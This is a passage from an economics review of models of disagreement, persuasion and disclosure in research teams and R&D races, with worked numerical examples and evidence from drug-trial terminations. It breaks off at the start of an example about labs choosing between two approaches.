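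If exactly one approach is good and nobody knows which, a manager cannot just hire its supporters. Ann and Bob still produce about 0.114, while two people who are optimistic about both approaches average 0.112. The pair that disagrees therefore does better, as in the second part of Proposition 4, but by about 2%. The optimists in this version can learn from a disappointing success, so they come much closer to matching that pair than the like-minded pairs of the 2024 version did.

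### Why would a convert switch?

Suppose Ann has a success worth 0.2 on A, and Bob has none. Bob now knows that A is good. He was already certain that B was good, and he learns nothing about B from Ann's success, so he is indifferent between the two approaches. Whether he switches to A depends on which equilibrium the players are in. In the most productive equilibrium, he does, and Ann's effort of 0.2317 depends on her expecting him to switch.

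In another equilibrium, Bob stays on B whenever he is indifferent. Ann's success then changes his behavior only if he has also discovered that B is poor. First-period effort drops to about 0.21, and most of the persuasion motive disappears. Bonomi states that the ranking in the second case of Proposition 5 does not depend on choosing the most productive equilibrium. In the example, the disagreeing pair is still ahead when both approaches are certainly good, but by less than 2% instead of 8%.

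Slightly milder priors, such as (0.9, 0.1) for Ann and (0.1, 0.9) for Bob, remove the tie. After Ann's success, Bob expects a success to be worth 0.2 on A and 0.185 on B, so he strictly prefers to switch. Each player chooses a first-period effort of 0.2105, compared with 0.1928 when both players put 0.9 on each approach. If both approaches are in fact good, total output is about 0.160 for the disagreeing pair and 0.153 for the like-minded pair. In this example, the disagreeing pair's advantage does not depend on how an indifferent player breaks a tie, but Proposition 5 covers only the extreme priors.

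This problem does not arise in the 2024 version, because a player who is persuaded adopts the other player's whole view. When Ann's breakthrough persuades Bob, he accepts that A works and that B does not, so he strictly prefers A.

This is convenient but somewhat strange, since a success on A is not usually evidence against B. It would be reasonable if Bob already believed that exactly one of the two approaches could work. For instance, someone who thinks a disease has a single cause can treat proof of one theory as disproof of its rival. The 2025 version rules out this inference by making the quality of each approach independent of the other's. Bonomi defends the 2024 rule as a description of how people behave, citing evidence that people cling to their own view until something surprises them and that disagreement encourages them to think in terms of two options.

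### Are the players better off?

The extra effort counts against the players' payoffs, so higher output need not mean higher payoffs. By Proposition 6, if both approaches are in fact good, each member of the disagreeing pair has a higher expected payoff than either member of any like-minded pair. In the 2025 example, Ann and Bob each receive about 0.126 over the two periods, and each of two optimists receives 0.12. If all players worked at the best joint level of 0.4 in both periods, each would receive 0.16.

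Like-minded players work too little because each ignores the benefit to the other. The persuasion motive offsets part of this shortfall, but effort stays well below 0.4, so the pair does not work too much. The simple 2024 example gives the same ranking, with payoffs of about 0.80 for Ann and Bob and 0.75 for two optimists.

An outsider who knows that both approaches are good would calculate these payoffs, but Ann would calculate quite different ones. She thinks Bob is wasting his time on B and that she has less than a one in four chance of changing his mind. She therefore expects to receive about 0.067 with Bob, compared with 0.12 with a partner who shared her faith in A. Bob would say the same about Ann and her work on A. If they could choose their own partners, each would choose someone who agreed with them, and both would lose the benefit of being paired with each other because neither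 believes it exists.

The result also depends on the approaches being good. If both are poor, the best joint effort is only 0.1, and even two optimists exceed it by working at 0.2. Disagreement then raises effort even further above the best level. Each player's expected first-period payoff falls from zero to about −0.004, because the cost of the effort now exceeds the value of what it produces. Bonomi is more cautious about welfare in the 2024 version for this kind of reason. He says that disagreement can make everyone better off when both approaches are good, but that little can be said in general, and that the cost to the team members could be very high even where society gains from their extra breakthroughs.

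## Why rivalry can reverse the wish to persuade

In a team, the optimist in the running example worked harder in the first period because a converted skeptic would go on to make breakthroughs that the optimist valued. For a rival, those later breakthroughs are a loss. Keep the same numbers (c = 4, R = 1, and a skeptic who moves from 0 to 0.25 after seeing a success) and set the stake at s = −0.5. The condition for the optimist's best first-period effort becomes

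4e = 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875

and effort falls from 0.25 to about 0.219. An early breakthrough is still worth 1 to the optimist, but it also teaches a competitor that the approach works, which costs the optimist 0.125 in the second period.

Bonomi reaches the same result in the 2024 version and concludes that disagreement should be more productive among people who want to spread their view than among people who want to exploit each other's errors. The direction of this conclusion is right, but some of the team results are more robust than it suggests.

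### Which team results survive

If the approach works, an optimist with a stake of −0.5 produces 0.219 breakthroughs on average in the first period and 0.25 in the second, and the skeptic's possible conversion adds about 0.055. The mixed pair's total is 0.52, still slightly more than the 0.5 average of the two like-minded pairs. The optimist would prefer that the skeptic not learn that the approach works, but can't hide a breakthrough and still has most of the original reason to want one. The mixed pair falls below the average only when the stake is lower than −0.8. At s = −1, where each player loses exactly what the other gains, it produces 0.48.

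The result for two approaches is more fragile. Ann, who is sure that only A works, and Bob, who is sure that only B does, both cut their first-period effort to 0.219. If both approaches work, Ann and Bob produce about 0.94 breakthroughs over the two periods, compared with 1.0 for two players who are optimistic about both. Any negative stake puts Ann and Bob behind the two optimists, whereas any positive stake, as in a team, puts them ahead.

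Ann and Bob are nevertheless better off for it. Rivals ignore the harm that their breakthroughs do to each other, so they work too hard from their joint point of view. The best joint effort solves 4e = 1 − 0.5 and is 0.125, half of what two optimists choose. The optimists' excess effort leaves them with an expected payoff of zero, while Ann and Bob get about 0.014 each if both approaches are good. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, proves a much more general result, that competitors in risky R&D work harder than a planner would have them work and their breakthroughs come inefficiently early. Disagreement between rivals mildly reduces this excess effort. Whether that benefits people outside the race depends on what the breakthroughs are worth to them.

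Rivalry also reverses the skeptic's persuasion motive, although the running example doesn't show this because its skeptic does no work. The 2025 version has milder skeptics, but it rewards everyone for the team's total output. Suppose instead that each player keeps the value of their own successes and loses half the value of the other's. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the optimist's persuasion motive goes from +0.0222 to −0.0111, and the skeptic's from −0.0078 to +0.0039. The skeptic expects a success to be worth little and to dampen the optimist's enthusiasm, which gives the skeptic a reason to work harder in a race.

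Together, these changes lower total effort by 0.0072, whereas persuasion raised it by 0.0144 in the team. The value of learning disappears at this stake because a player loses exactly as much from the rival's use of the new knowledge as they gain from their own. An organiser who wanted the most effort from several such races would therefore match optimists with optimists and skeptics with skeptics, the opposite of Bonomi's advice for teams.

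### Bonomi's double reversal

Bonomi also claims that the team results hold again under a negative stake if harder work reveals less about an approach. An optimist still wants to keep a rival skeptical but now does so by working harder, so disagreement again raises the optimist's effort. If the stake is negative enough, a mixed pair again produces more than any like-minded pair. Bonomi omits the proofs, saying they would closely follow the earlier ones, and explains the intuition only for a single approach.

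The second condition is hard to satisfy, because effort can hide the truth only if the quality of an approach is clearest when nobody is working on it. The condition fails in the breakthrough example, where a player who does no work has no breakthroughs and so reveals nothing to the rival.

Bonomi illustrates this with an approach whose output may have a fixed part. On the optimistic view, output is γ₀ + γ₁e plus random noise, where e is effort. On the skeptical view, it is γ₂e plus noise, with γ₂ larger than γ₁. Take γ₀ = 1, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.6. At zero effort, the two views predict outputs of 1 and 0, and an observer can tell them apart fairly easily. At an effort of 1, they predict 1.2 and 0.6. These predictions are closer together, so the same noise makes it harder to see who is right.

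This example conflicts with another assumption of the model, that optimists work harder than skeptics. If a player's payoff is output minus an effort cost of ½e², the optimist expects each unit of effort to add 0.2 to output and chooses 0.2, while the skeptic expects 0.6 and chooses 0.6. A converted skeptic would work less, which a rival would welcome. With a stake of −0.5, the optimist would therefore want to reveal the truth, and would do so by reducing effort after all.

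If the noise is the same at every level of effort and payoffs are linear in output, no choice of numbers can make extra effort hide who is right without also making the skeptic work harder than the optimist. With constant noise, extra effort makes it harder to tell from the results who is right only when it brings their predictions closer together. That happens only when the skeptic expects a little extra effort to add more output than the optimist does, and with linear payoffs, a skeptic who expects this works harder.

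The claim requires either payoffs that rise faster than output or noise that grows with effort. Growing noise is at least believable, because when a lab puts ten times the staff and equipment into a project, an observer may be unable to tell whether the method or the money produced the result. With ordinary bell-shaped noise, though, harder work would also make very bad results more likely, which Bonomi's assumptions exclude. Bonomi considers the original pairing of a positive stake with informative effort more realistic. Effort still seems more likely to be informative among rivals, in which case disagreement makes the optimist work less.

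### A race for a prize

A constant stake cannot represent a race for a prize, so the following example does not assume one. The example does not come from Bonomi's papers.

Ann and Bob still hold the same opposed views, effort e costs 2e², and a player who makes a breakthrough in the first period earns 1. In the second period, a player who succeeds alone earns 1, and if both succeed, they split it. If only Ann makes a breakthrough in the first period, Bob adopts her whole view and switches to A, as in Bonomi's 2024 version.

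If Bob stays on B, Ann expects no competition, so she works at 0.25 and expects a second-period payoff of 0.25 − 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. If he moves to A, a success is worth only 1 − e/2 to a player whose rival works at e, because the rival may also succeed. Each player then sets 4e = 1 − e/2 and works at 0.222, and Ann's expected payoff is 0.0988. Converting Bob therefore reduces her expected payoff by about 0.026, so her first-period condition is 4e = 1 − 0.026 and she chooses 0.2434 instead of 0.25.

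That cut is less than 3%. Two players who work at 0.222 both succeed only about one time in twenty, so Bob would seldom get in Ann's way if she converted him. When effort is easier, both succeed more often. With c = 2, converting Bob would leave her 0.09 worse off, and she would cut her first-period effort by 9%.

Ann may also be mistaken about her own interest. Suppose that B in fact works as well as A. If Bob stays on B, he sometimes takes half of a prize that Ann thought was hers, and her true expected payoff in the second period is 0.0938. Both also work too hard, because each dismisses a rival on a different approach. If Bob joined her on A, they would take each other seriously and ease off, and her expected payoff would rise to 0.0988. Ann would therefore gain by persuading him, but she holds back because she wrongly thinks he is making a mistake that helps her.

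### When a rival still wants a convert

Now suppose Bob's approach is dangerous. Each unit of his effort on B carries a probability h of a shared disaster, which would harm all players no matter who caused it. Ann would lose D. Bob doesn't believe in the danger and would keep his effort at 0.25. If he stays on B in the second period, Ann's expected loss from a disaster is 0.25 × hD. She gains by converting him when this exceeds the 0.026 she would lose from his competition, which happens when hD is above about 0.105.

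This is a low bar. If the disaster would cost Ann as much as ten prizes, h needs to be only about 1%, which at Bob's level of effort means a chance of disaster of about 1 in 380. Above the threshold, she works harder than she would with no rival at all: her first-period effort is 0.275 when hD = 0.5 and 0.306 when hD = 1. For other costs of effort, the threshold is

hD > ½ × (1 − c²/(c + ½)²)

which gives 0.18 for c = 2. More frequent collisions over the prize make Ann less willing to invite Bob over.

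The calculation assumes that A itself is safe. If A were as dangerous as B, persuading Bob to switch to A would reduce the risk only because he would work slightly less there. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs in which, as here, each competes for a private prize and bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. The labs in that model don't disagree about approaches, so they have no one to persuade.

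Common standards can also make a rival want converts, and here one stake is not enough. In a standards war, a firm may gain when others succeed with its own technology and lose when they succeed with the competing one. Give Ann a stake s_A in Bob's successes on A and a stake s_B in his successes on B, and suppose that he would work at 0.25 on either. With R_A and R_B for the returns that she expects from a unit of his effort, the persuasion motive in Bonomi's two-approach condition becomes

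0.25 × (s_A·R_A − s_B·R_B)

If Bob would pay licence fees or bring more customers to Ann's standard, s_A may be positive, and she then wants to convert him much as a teammate would. She may want to convert him even when s_A is negative. Suppose s_A = −0.2, s_B = −0.5, R_A = 1 and R_B = 0.6. Each unit of effort that Bob moves from B to A lowers her payoff by 0.2 through competition on her own standard, but raises it by 0.3 by weakening the other one. If she were certain that B would fail, R_B would be zero, so she would gain nothing from weakening B and would rather Bob stayed there.

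Standards wars are therefore a good example of Bonomi's kind of persuasion when firms need others to join their standard. They are a much weaker example when a firm could take the whole market alone while its competitor kept pursuing a technology that would fail.

A third reason to want a convert is that players on the same approach can learn from each other's work. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier models in which disclosing an intermediate success benefits both the inventor and its opponent through such spillovers. In the prize example, suppose that a fraction of each player's effort on A also counts towards the other's chance of success, while Bob's work on B is of no use to Ann. Ann then gains by converting Bob if that fraction exceeds roughly 15%.

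How much knowledge leaks out depends partly on the law. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) considers whether extra research by the firm investing more makes the other firm's research more or less effective, and relates the answer to patent strength, ease of reverse engineering and the extent of spillovers. Strong patents tend to give the bigger investor exclusive control, so a convert gains little from that investor's work and can contribute little in return. At the other extreme, if all the labs in Gan's model publish their findings at once, none can get ahead and the contest for the prize disappears.

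### Races that end at the first success

Ann has a reason to convert Bob, or to avoid converting him, only if the race continues after her breakthrough. If the first success wins everything, there is no second period in which a convert could help or hurt her, so the persuasion motive is zero. Competition can still be intense. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, find that when identical firms race to invest and the winner takes all, the rush to be first uses up all the potential gains.

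Persuasion therefore requires intermediate results, which show that an approach has promise but do not win the prize. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, give the example of messenger RNA technology, a building block for COVID-19 vaccines. In their model, two firms can develop a product with an old technology or first search for a faster new one.

Suppose development with the old technology takes five years on average, finding the new one takes two and a half, and finishing the product with it takes one more. If the firms can see each other's progress and cannot patent the new technology, both start by searching for it. As soon as one finds it, the other switches to the old technology. The second firm then has about a 17% chance of winning, compared with 14% if it kept searching.

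So an early success can drive a rival away from the successful approach, whereas in Bonomi's game it draws the other player in. Neither firm has changed its opinion of either technology, but the laggard no longer has time to find the new one, which it still thinks is better. Kim and Poggi call this the fall-back strategy, and with these numbers it appears when the average search takes between 2 years and 3 years 4 months. If the search were quicker, the laggard would carry on, and if it were slower, neither firm would have started. Nishihara and Ohyama likewise find that competition between two firms affects which technology they aim for as well as when they invest.

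### Being ahead and being behind

Economists who study R&D races have mostly focused on how players respond to a lead. The extreme case is preemption, in which one player's lead keeps the other out. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and the research is profitable for one firm but not for two. A firm that starts even slightly earlier stays ahead as long as it continues, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile whatever the other does. Both firms can see that the follower will have to quit at that point, so the follower quits at once, even though it might have won with luck.

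An intermediate stage changes this, because luck can put the follower in front. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and research costs each firm 1 a year. A firm needs a preliminary invention, which arrives at a rate of 0.15 a year, and then a final one, which arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. Ignoring discounting, both firms find it worthwhile to compete for the preliminary invention. Once one firm has it, the other would expect to gain 4 if it caught up. Since it would catch up at a rate of only 0.15 a year, trying is worth 0.6 a year, which is less than the research costs. The follower therefore drops out, and the leader expects to make 8 from the rest of the race.

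The laggard's decision depends on what it thinks of the approach. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a rival's intermediate success lowers the laggard's chance of winning but may also suggest that the problem is easier than the laggard thought. Suppose the success convinces the laggard that the preliminary invention arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year, twice what it had believed. Catching up is then worth 1.2 a year, so the laggard stays in, and the leader expects 6.5 instead of 8.

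Disagreement affects whether a leader wants a rival to see its breakthrough. A rival who already believed in the approach learns only that it has fallen behind and may give up, so the leader would like it to see the breakthrough. A skeptic also learns that the approach works and may become a greater threat, so the leader would often prefer that the skeptic not see it.

Bonomi's game leaves out the discouraging effect of a lead, because a first-period success changes beliefs but gives nobody a head start. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen 1989, unpublished) shows that in a race that can last just two periods, players work hardest when they are level. In the first period, a leader works harder than a follower, because a follower who catches up faces a hard contest in the second period that a leader who stays ahead avoids. Like the persuasion motive, this difference in effort arises because players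 look ahead to second-period effort, but it doesn't require them to disagree.

But laggards do not always give up. In Doraszelski (2003), *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's past work keeps adding to its chance of discovery, so a firm that knows a lot can reduce its effort, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski wanted to explain cases such as the Human Genome Project, which sharply increased its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998.

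Laboratory experiments have not settled whether leaders invest more than followers. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of people invest in simulated patent races with spillovers. On average, players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they trailed. They also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from a spillover. But Kassab and Xie also describe a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which leaders did not invest more than followers. The players in Kassab and Xie's races had complete information, so none of their investment can have been meant to change anyone's opinion of an approach.

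A laggard can also respond by taking more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which offered speed and a chance to catch up. This complicates the case in which Ann wants to convert Bob because she fears a shared disaster. Her early breakthrough on A might persuade him to leave B, the dangerous approach. But if it only leaves him behind, he may pursue B more recklessly than if she had never succeeded.

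## What successes, failures and silence teach a rival

An early result can win over a rival only by changing the rival's beliefs. Bonomi's two versions use different rules for how beliefs change, and neither covers a player who simply doubts that the approach works.

### Two rules for changing one's mind

The 2024 version uses the same kind of statistical test as the 2023 draft, so players switch views only when the results surprise them. Bonomi requires strong evidence for a switch, so a player whose view is true would rarely abandon it. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is limited to 5%. In the running example, one breakthrough still converts the skeptic, but a failure is much less likely to convert the optimist, because effort of 0.25 fails three times in four even if the approach works. The optimist is certain to switch only after effort of at least 0.95 has failed.

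In the 2025 version, a rival learns the truth from a success and nothing from a failure. Good and poor approaches succeed equally often in that model, so under Bayes' rule a failure should not change the rival's beliefs.

A Bayesian who doubts that the approach works at all should learn something from failure. Suppose an optimist with a prior of 0.9 sees effort of 0.25 fail. The chance of this was 0.75 if the approach works and 1 if it doesn't, so the optimist's belief falls to

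0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1) = 0.871

A skeptic who started at 0.1 falls to 0.077. A breakthrough is much stronger evidence than a failure. One breakthrough makes both players certain, while it would take eight failures in a row, each at an effort of 0.25, to bring the optimist below 0.5.

The persuasion motive is almost as strong for these players as for convinced ones. In a team with s = 1, each player's second-period effort is a quarter of their belief. An optimist who ignored the future would choose an effort of 0.225. A breakthrough would raise the skeptic's later effort to 0.25, while a failure would leave it at about 0.02. The chance to persuade the skeptic raises the optimist's effort to about 0.28, if we ignore the skeptic's small first-period effort. This is an increase of 23%, compared with 25% when both players were convinced.

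Even two optimists would now be a little discouraged by failure, though, so each has a small reason to work harder to keep up the other's morale. This motive is about a seventh as strong as the motive to persuade a skeptic.

Whether the players can see each other's effort also begins to matter. After a visible effort of 0.5 fails, the skeptic's belief drops to 0.053 instead of 0.077. An optimist whose effort is visible therefore holds back very slightly, choosing 0.274 instead of 0.278. A rival would instead try harder when its effort is visible, because a visible failure helps keep the skeptic away from the approach.

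### Why each side expects the evidence to help it

In the earlier example of a public test, the optimist and the skeptic each expected the result to favour their own view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that this expectation is very general. Suppose two people know each other's priors and both update by Bayes' rule. If A's prior estimate of the approach, m_A, is higher than B's, m_B, then

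m_B ≤ A's forecast of B's estimate after a weak test ≤ A's forecast after a stronger test ≤ m_A

One test is stronger than another if adding some random error to its results could reproduce the other's results. B makes the same forecast about A, with the roles reversed.

The table extends the earlier example to more accurate tests, with the optimist still at 0.9 and the skeptic at 0.1. An 80% accurate test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the approach works.

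| Test | Skeptic's later belief, as the optimist forecasts it | Optimist's later belief, as the skeptic forecasts it | Gap that both expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 80% accurate | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 95% accurate | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Perfect | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

Both players expect a better test to bring their beliefs closer together on average, but each expects the other's belief to shift. A particular result can still widen the gap. If the 80% accurate test fails, players at 0.9 and 0.5 drop to 0.69 and 0.20, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49.

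In Bonomi's game, hard work plays the role of the stronger test. The theorem always holds when there are two possibilities, such as that the approach works or it doesn't. With more possibilities, it needs further conditions, including that better results are always evidence of a better approach.

Suppose an approach may be worthless, fair or excellent, with values of 0, 1 and 2. The optimist's probabilities for these are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and the skeptic's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A test shows only whether the approach is fair. The optimist expects it to show that the approach is not fair, which would lead the skeptic to think it was probably worthless. On average, the optimist expects the test to lower the skeptic's estimate of the approach's value from 0.7 to 0.49, and so would rather not run it. A strange early result from a radical method might have this effect.

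### Agreeing to a test for opposite reasons

People who disagree may both want the same test. *Machiavellian Experimentation* (Xie and Xie, 2015) describes a reformer and a conservative who share power and can each veto a new policy. They can adopt the policy in full, try it on a small scale or do nothing. A trial shows which of them was right, and that person gains power at the other's expense.

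Suppose the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, ignoring the costs and benefits of the policy itself. A reformer who gives the policy a 0.9 chance of working expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a conclusive trial. A conservative who gives it a 0.1 chance also expects to gain 0.8, because the policy will probably fail in their view. But a conservative who gives it a 0.6 chance expects to lose 0.2 and would veto the trial. Extreme disagreement therefore gets the trial approved, while a moderate on either side can block it. If nobody gained power by being right, an extreme conservative would veto the trial as a waste, and only a moderate one might accept it.

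Xie and Xie use the model to explain why, from the late 1970s, conservative Chinese leaders allowed market experiments that they could have blocked. The explanation fits the events, but a historical narrative can't show that this was the leaders' reason.

Each rival in this model wants credit for being right, not to change the other's mind, and the desire for credit can outweigh the fear of making a convert. In the running example, with a stake of −0.5, the optimist lost 0.125 by converting the skeptic. If an early breakthrough also brought new investors worth more than 0.125, the optimist would want everyone to see it. Aumann thought it absurd for both players in a zero-sum game to expect to win, but in this model the experiment gets approved because both expect to win.

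### What a player can learn from silence

For much of a race there are no results. This silence is evidence against whichever possibility would have ended it sooner. If only a sound approach can produce results, silence makes it less likely that the approach is sound, and the effect is stronger when more firms are trying it. Suppose that each firm working on a sound approach succeeds at a rate of 0.25 a year. Two years without a success lower the belief that the approach is sound from 0.9 to 0.85 if one firm is working on it, and to 0.77 if two are.

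Silence can also be good news. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models firms that may find proof that a technology works or proof that it doesn't. Each firm sees only its own findings, and proof of failure arrives faster. If proof of failure arrives at a rate of 0.4 a year and proof of success at 0.1, a firm that starts with a 0.5 estimate of the probability that the technology works raises it to 0.65 after two years of finding nothing.

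Nobody can learn from silence about work that has not had time to produce a result. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race in which investors try one after another and each result arrives after a fixed lag. If the lag is long enough, investment comes in bursts. Investors stay out when so many earlier attempts are pending that somebody else will probably win. Investment resumes once those attempts have failed, even though the failures have made everyone more pessimistic. Every investor who stays out is therefore less pessimistic than at least one who invests.

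### Hidden dead ends

Silence is harder to interpret when firms can hide their failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable product or to a dead end. They can also switch to a safe line, which is less valuable but certain to pay off eventually. Everyone sees a success, but only the firm that reaches a dead end knows about it. That firm quietly switches to the safe line and leaves its rival to waste time on the risky one.

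The rival knows this could happen. Suppose it gives the risky line a 0.6 chance of being good, and each firm has an even chance of reaching an outcome, good or bad, in the first year. If firms had to report dead ends, a year without news would leave the belief at 0.6, because outcomes arrive equally fast on good and bad lines. The rival learns nothing from failure in Bonomi's 2025 version for the same reason. When firms hide dead ends, a year without news is certain if the line is bad but has only an even chance if it is good, so the belief falls to 0.43. If a good outcome is worth 10 and the safe line 5, the expected value of success on the risky line falls from 6 to 4.3, which may be enough to make the rival switch.

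Akcigit and Liu find two kinds of waste: firms repeat each other's dead ends, and they abandon lines of research that would have worked. In the second case, the slower firm switches first. They propose that a third party collect payments from both firms in advance and pay whichever firm reports a dead end. This restores the efficient outcome in their model, where the third party knows how much each discovery is worth. Firms in a real race might find the scheme harder to trust.

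Hidden failures can also make a firm suspicious of its own lead. Bai describes a 2021 model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which a firm about to invest before its rival has to consider whether the rival has already found a fatal flaw and left, so it investigates further.

### Learning from a rival who quits

A firm can also reveal what it knows by staying in a race or leaving it. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) models a winner-take-all race between an established firm and a startup. The firms are identical except that the established firm has better private information about whether the innovation is feasible. Each firm can see the other quit, and a firm that quits cannot return.

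Suppose an established firm and a startup both begin by estimating a 0.5 chance that the research can succeed, and research is worth its cost only if that chance is above 0.25. Each firm then receives a private signal, which is right 80% of the time for the established firm and 60% for the startup. If the established firm's signal is bad, its estimate drops to 0.2 and it quits at once. A startup with a good signal sees it quit and lowers its own estimate from 0.6 to 0.27, which is just high enough to carry on alone.

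When the signals are reversed, the startup has bad news, but it sees that the established firm has stayed. Its belief rises from 0.4 to 0.73, so it stays too. Only the startup is ever alone in the race, and in all other cases the firms have equal chances, so the startup wins more often despite being less informed.

The pessimistic established firm could wait and learn from the startup, but by the time the startup's behaviour revealed anything, too many months would have passed without success for that to help. The established firm still wouldn't gain by knowing less, because its information saves it from expensive mistakes. The startup's advantage in this example is also small, adding less than one percentage point to its chance of winning.

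Awaya and Krishna point out that a startup that carries on after a better-informed firm has quit looks overconfident, even when it is fully rational. An observer could easily mistake its behaviour for open disagreement. However, the startup in their model loses some confidence when the other firm leaves, so it gives up sooner than it would have on its own signal alone. A startup in open disagreement would carry on as before, because it already knew what the other firm thought.

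### When effort itself carries news

Effort can also reveal private information. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) models two players who try out a risky project and both learn from whatever either finds. Each sees how hard the other works, and one has private information from the start.

Suppose the uninformed player thinks their rival is equally likely to be an optimist with belief 0.8 or a pessimist with belief 0.2, so their own belief is 0.5. If a pessimist would keep working only half the time, seeing the rival continue to work hard raises the probability that they are an optimist to two thirds. The uninformed player's belief rises to 0.6, and after another such round to 0.68. The lack of a breakthrough lowers all these beliefs in the meantime, but the rival's continued effort can raise the uninformed player's belief by more. The uninformed player then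 works harder over time, which gives a pessimist a reason to keep pretending to be an optimist.

This is signalling, not persuasion in Bonomi's sense, because the effort changes beliefs without producing any result. It works only if the other player can see the effort and thinks there may be good information behind it. Bonomi rules out signalling in the 2025 version by hiding effort. In the 2024 version players see each other's effort, but it makes no difference, because a skeptic already knows what the optimist believes and thinks it is wrong. One way to tell signalling from persuasion would be to show the skeptic the optimist's budget but none of the results, since only signalling could then change the skeptic's mind.

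In a race, a player with good news would presumably prefer to look pessimistic, and might keep visible effort low. Kartik and colleagues show that a player gains less from creating a costly false impression when the audience will receive better independent information, because the player expects that information to correct more of that impression.

### Choosing what to disclose

If the rival optimist in the running example could hide a breakthrough, they would have no reason to hold back and would work at 0.25 instead of 0.219. A convinced skeptic would not suspect this, since they never expected the approach to produce anything. Concealment is harder when the other player thinks there may be something to find. In Che and Kartik's model, for example, the decision maker suspects a silent adviser of hiding bad news.

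In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) ask when a firm would voluntarily reveal a success. Two firms must solve a first stage, which may be impossible, before they can work on a routine second stage. A firm that publishes its first-stage solution collects a reward but lets its rival start on the second stage. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm publishes a solution it finds early, hides one it finds later, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain date.

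A firm hides a late solution because its rival is close to giving up. Each firm knows this, so it learns less from the other's silence after publication stops. It still becomes more pessimistic, because a rival with a hidden solution might have finished the second stage and won by now. In Choi's model, a rival's intermediate success can encourage the laggard, but the model assumes that the laggard sees the success. In Song and Zhao's equilibrium, the laggard sees it only early in the race.

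Voluntary tests have a similar problem. Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to a firm that knows something about the quality of its product and can pay for a public test. The more accurate the test, the fewer firms take it. A firm that is only just good enough to want the test benefits from being grouped with better firms, and an accurate result would separate them.

### Evidence from drug trials

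Drug development offers unusually good data on how firms react to a competitor's failure, because firms announce when they abandon a drug and outsiders can see which projects are similar. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug aimed at a particular disease as a project. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how often firms dropped a project in the two quarters after a competitor's failure, and compared this with the rate for projects of the same age and in the same disease area that had received no such news.

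Firms dropped their own projects at a 109% higher rate after a competitor's drug failed if both drugs were for the same disease and acted on the same biological target. The rate rose by 17% if the drugs shared only the target, and did not change on average if they shared only the disease. In less crowded markets, though, firms became less likely to drop their projects when the failed drug shared only the disease, as one would expect if they had lost a competitor and learned little about their own drug.

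So firms learned from their rivals' failures, and on average this affected their decisions more than the weaker competition did. The absolute effect was small. Firms dropped about 1.2% of projects in an ordinary quarter, so even the doubled rate left more than 97% of them running. Firms with drugs in phase III, which had much more evidence of their own, did not react to phase II failures.

Krieger also tested whether similar drugs were just failing at about the same time, without either firm learning from the other. Exits did not rise before the competitor's announcement, and the results held in several checks that excluded projects likely to be failing anyway. Some firms have also cited a competitor's failure as their reason for stopping. NewLink Genetics did so when it stopped a trial of a drug with the same target as Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat, which had failed in 2018.

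This evidence doesn't contradict Bonomi's rule that failure teaches nothing. In the 2025 version, failure means that nothing happened, whereas a failed trial is a visible bad result, much like a disappointing success in that version. Krieger observed what firms did, not what they believed beforehand, so the data can't show whether firms that carried on were in open disagreement with those that quit. The firms that carried on may have had encouraging results of their own.

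Krieger's data also cover only the failures that firms announced. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues find in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that before 2017, firms reported 85% of successful phase II trials within two years of completion but only 60% of unsuccessful ones. Suppose a trial has a one in three chance of success. If its sponsor has reported nothing two years after completion, a competitor should lower its estimate of that chance to about 16%.

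In 2017 a new US rule required firms to publish trial results whether or not the drug won approval. The reporting rate for unsuccessful trials rose to 75%, as intended, but research also slowed. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials that firms followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

Cunningham and colleagues think that firms were waiting to learn from each other. Comparing the years before and after the rule can't exclude other causes, such as rising costs. But only after the rule took effect were firms less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, which supports the waiting explanation.

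## How disagreement spreads effort across approaches

In Bonomi's game with two approaches, Ann and Bob gain nothing by choosing different ones, because two successes on the same approach are worth as much as two on different approaches. In a race to solve a single problem, a second solution adds little to the first, so it matters whether the labs try the same approach. Rivals who disagree about which approach is best will often try different ones, which could make a discovery more likely even if disagreement had no effect on how hard anyone works.

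### When labs that agree crowd together

In this invented example, exactly one of two approaches, A and B, works. Each of two labs picks one and has a 0.5 chance of solving the problem if it picked correctly. A lab that succeeds alone wins a prize of 1, and if both succeed, they split it.

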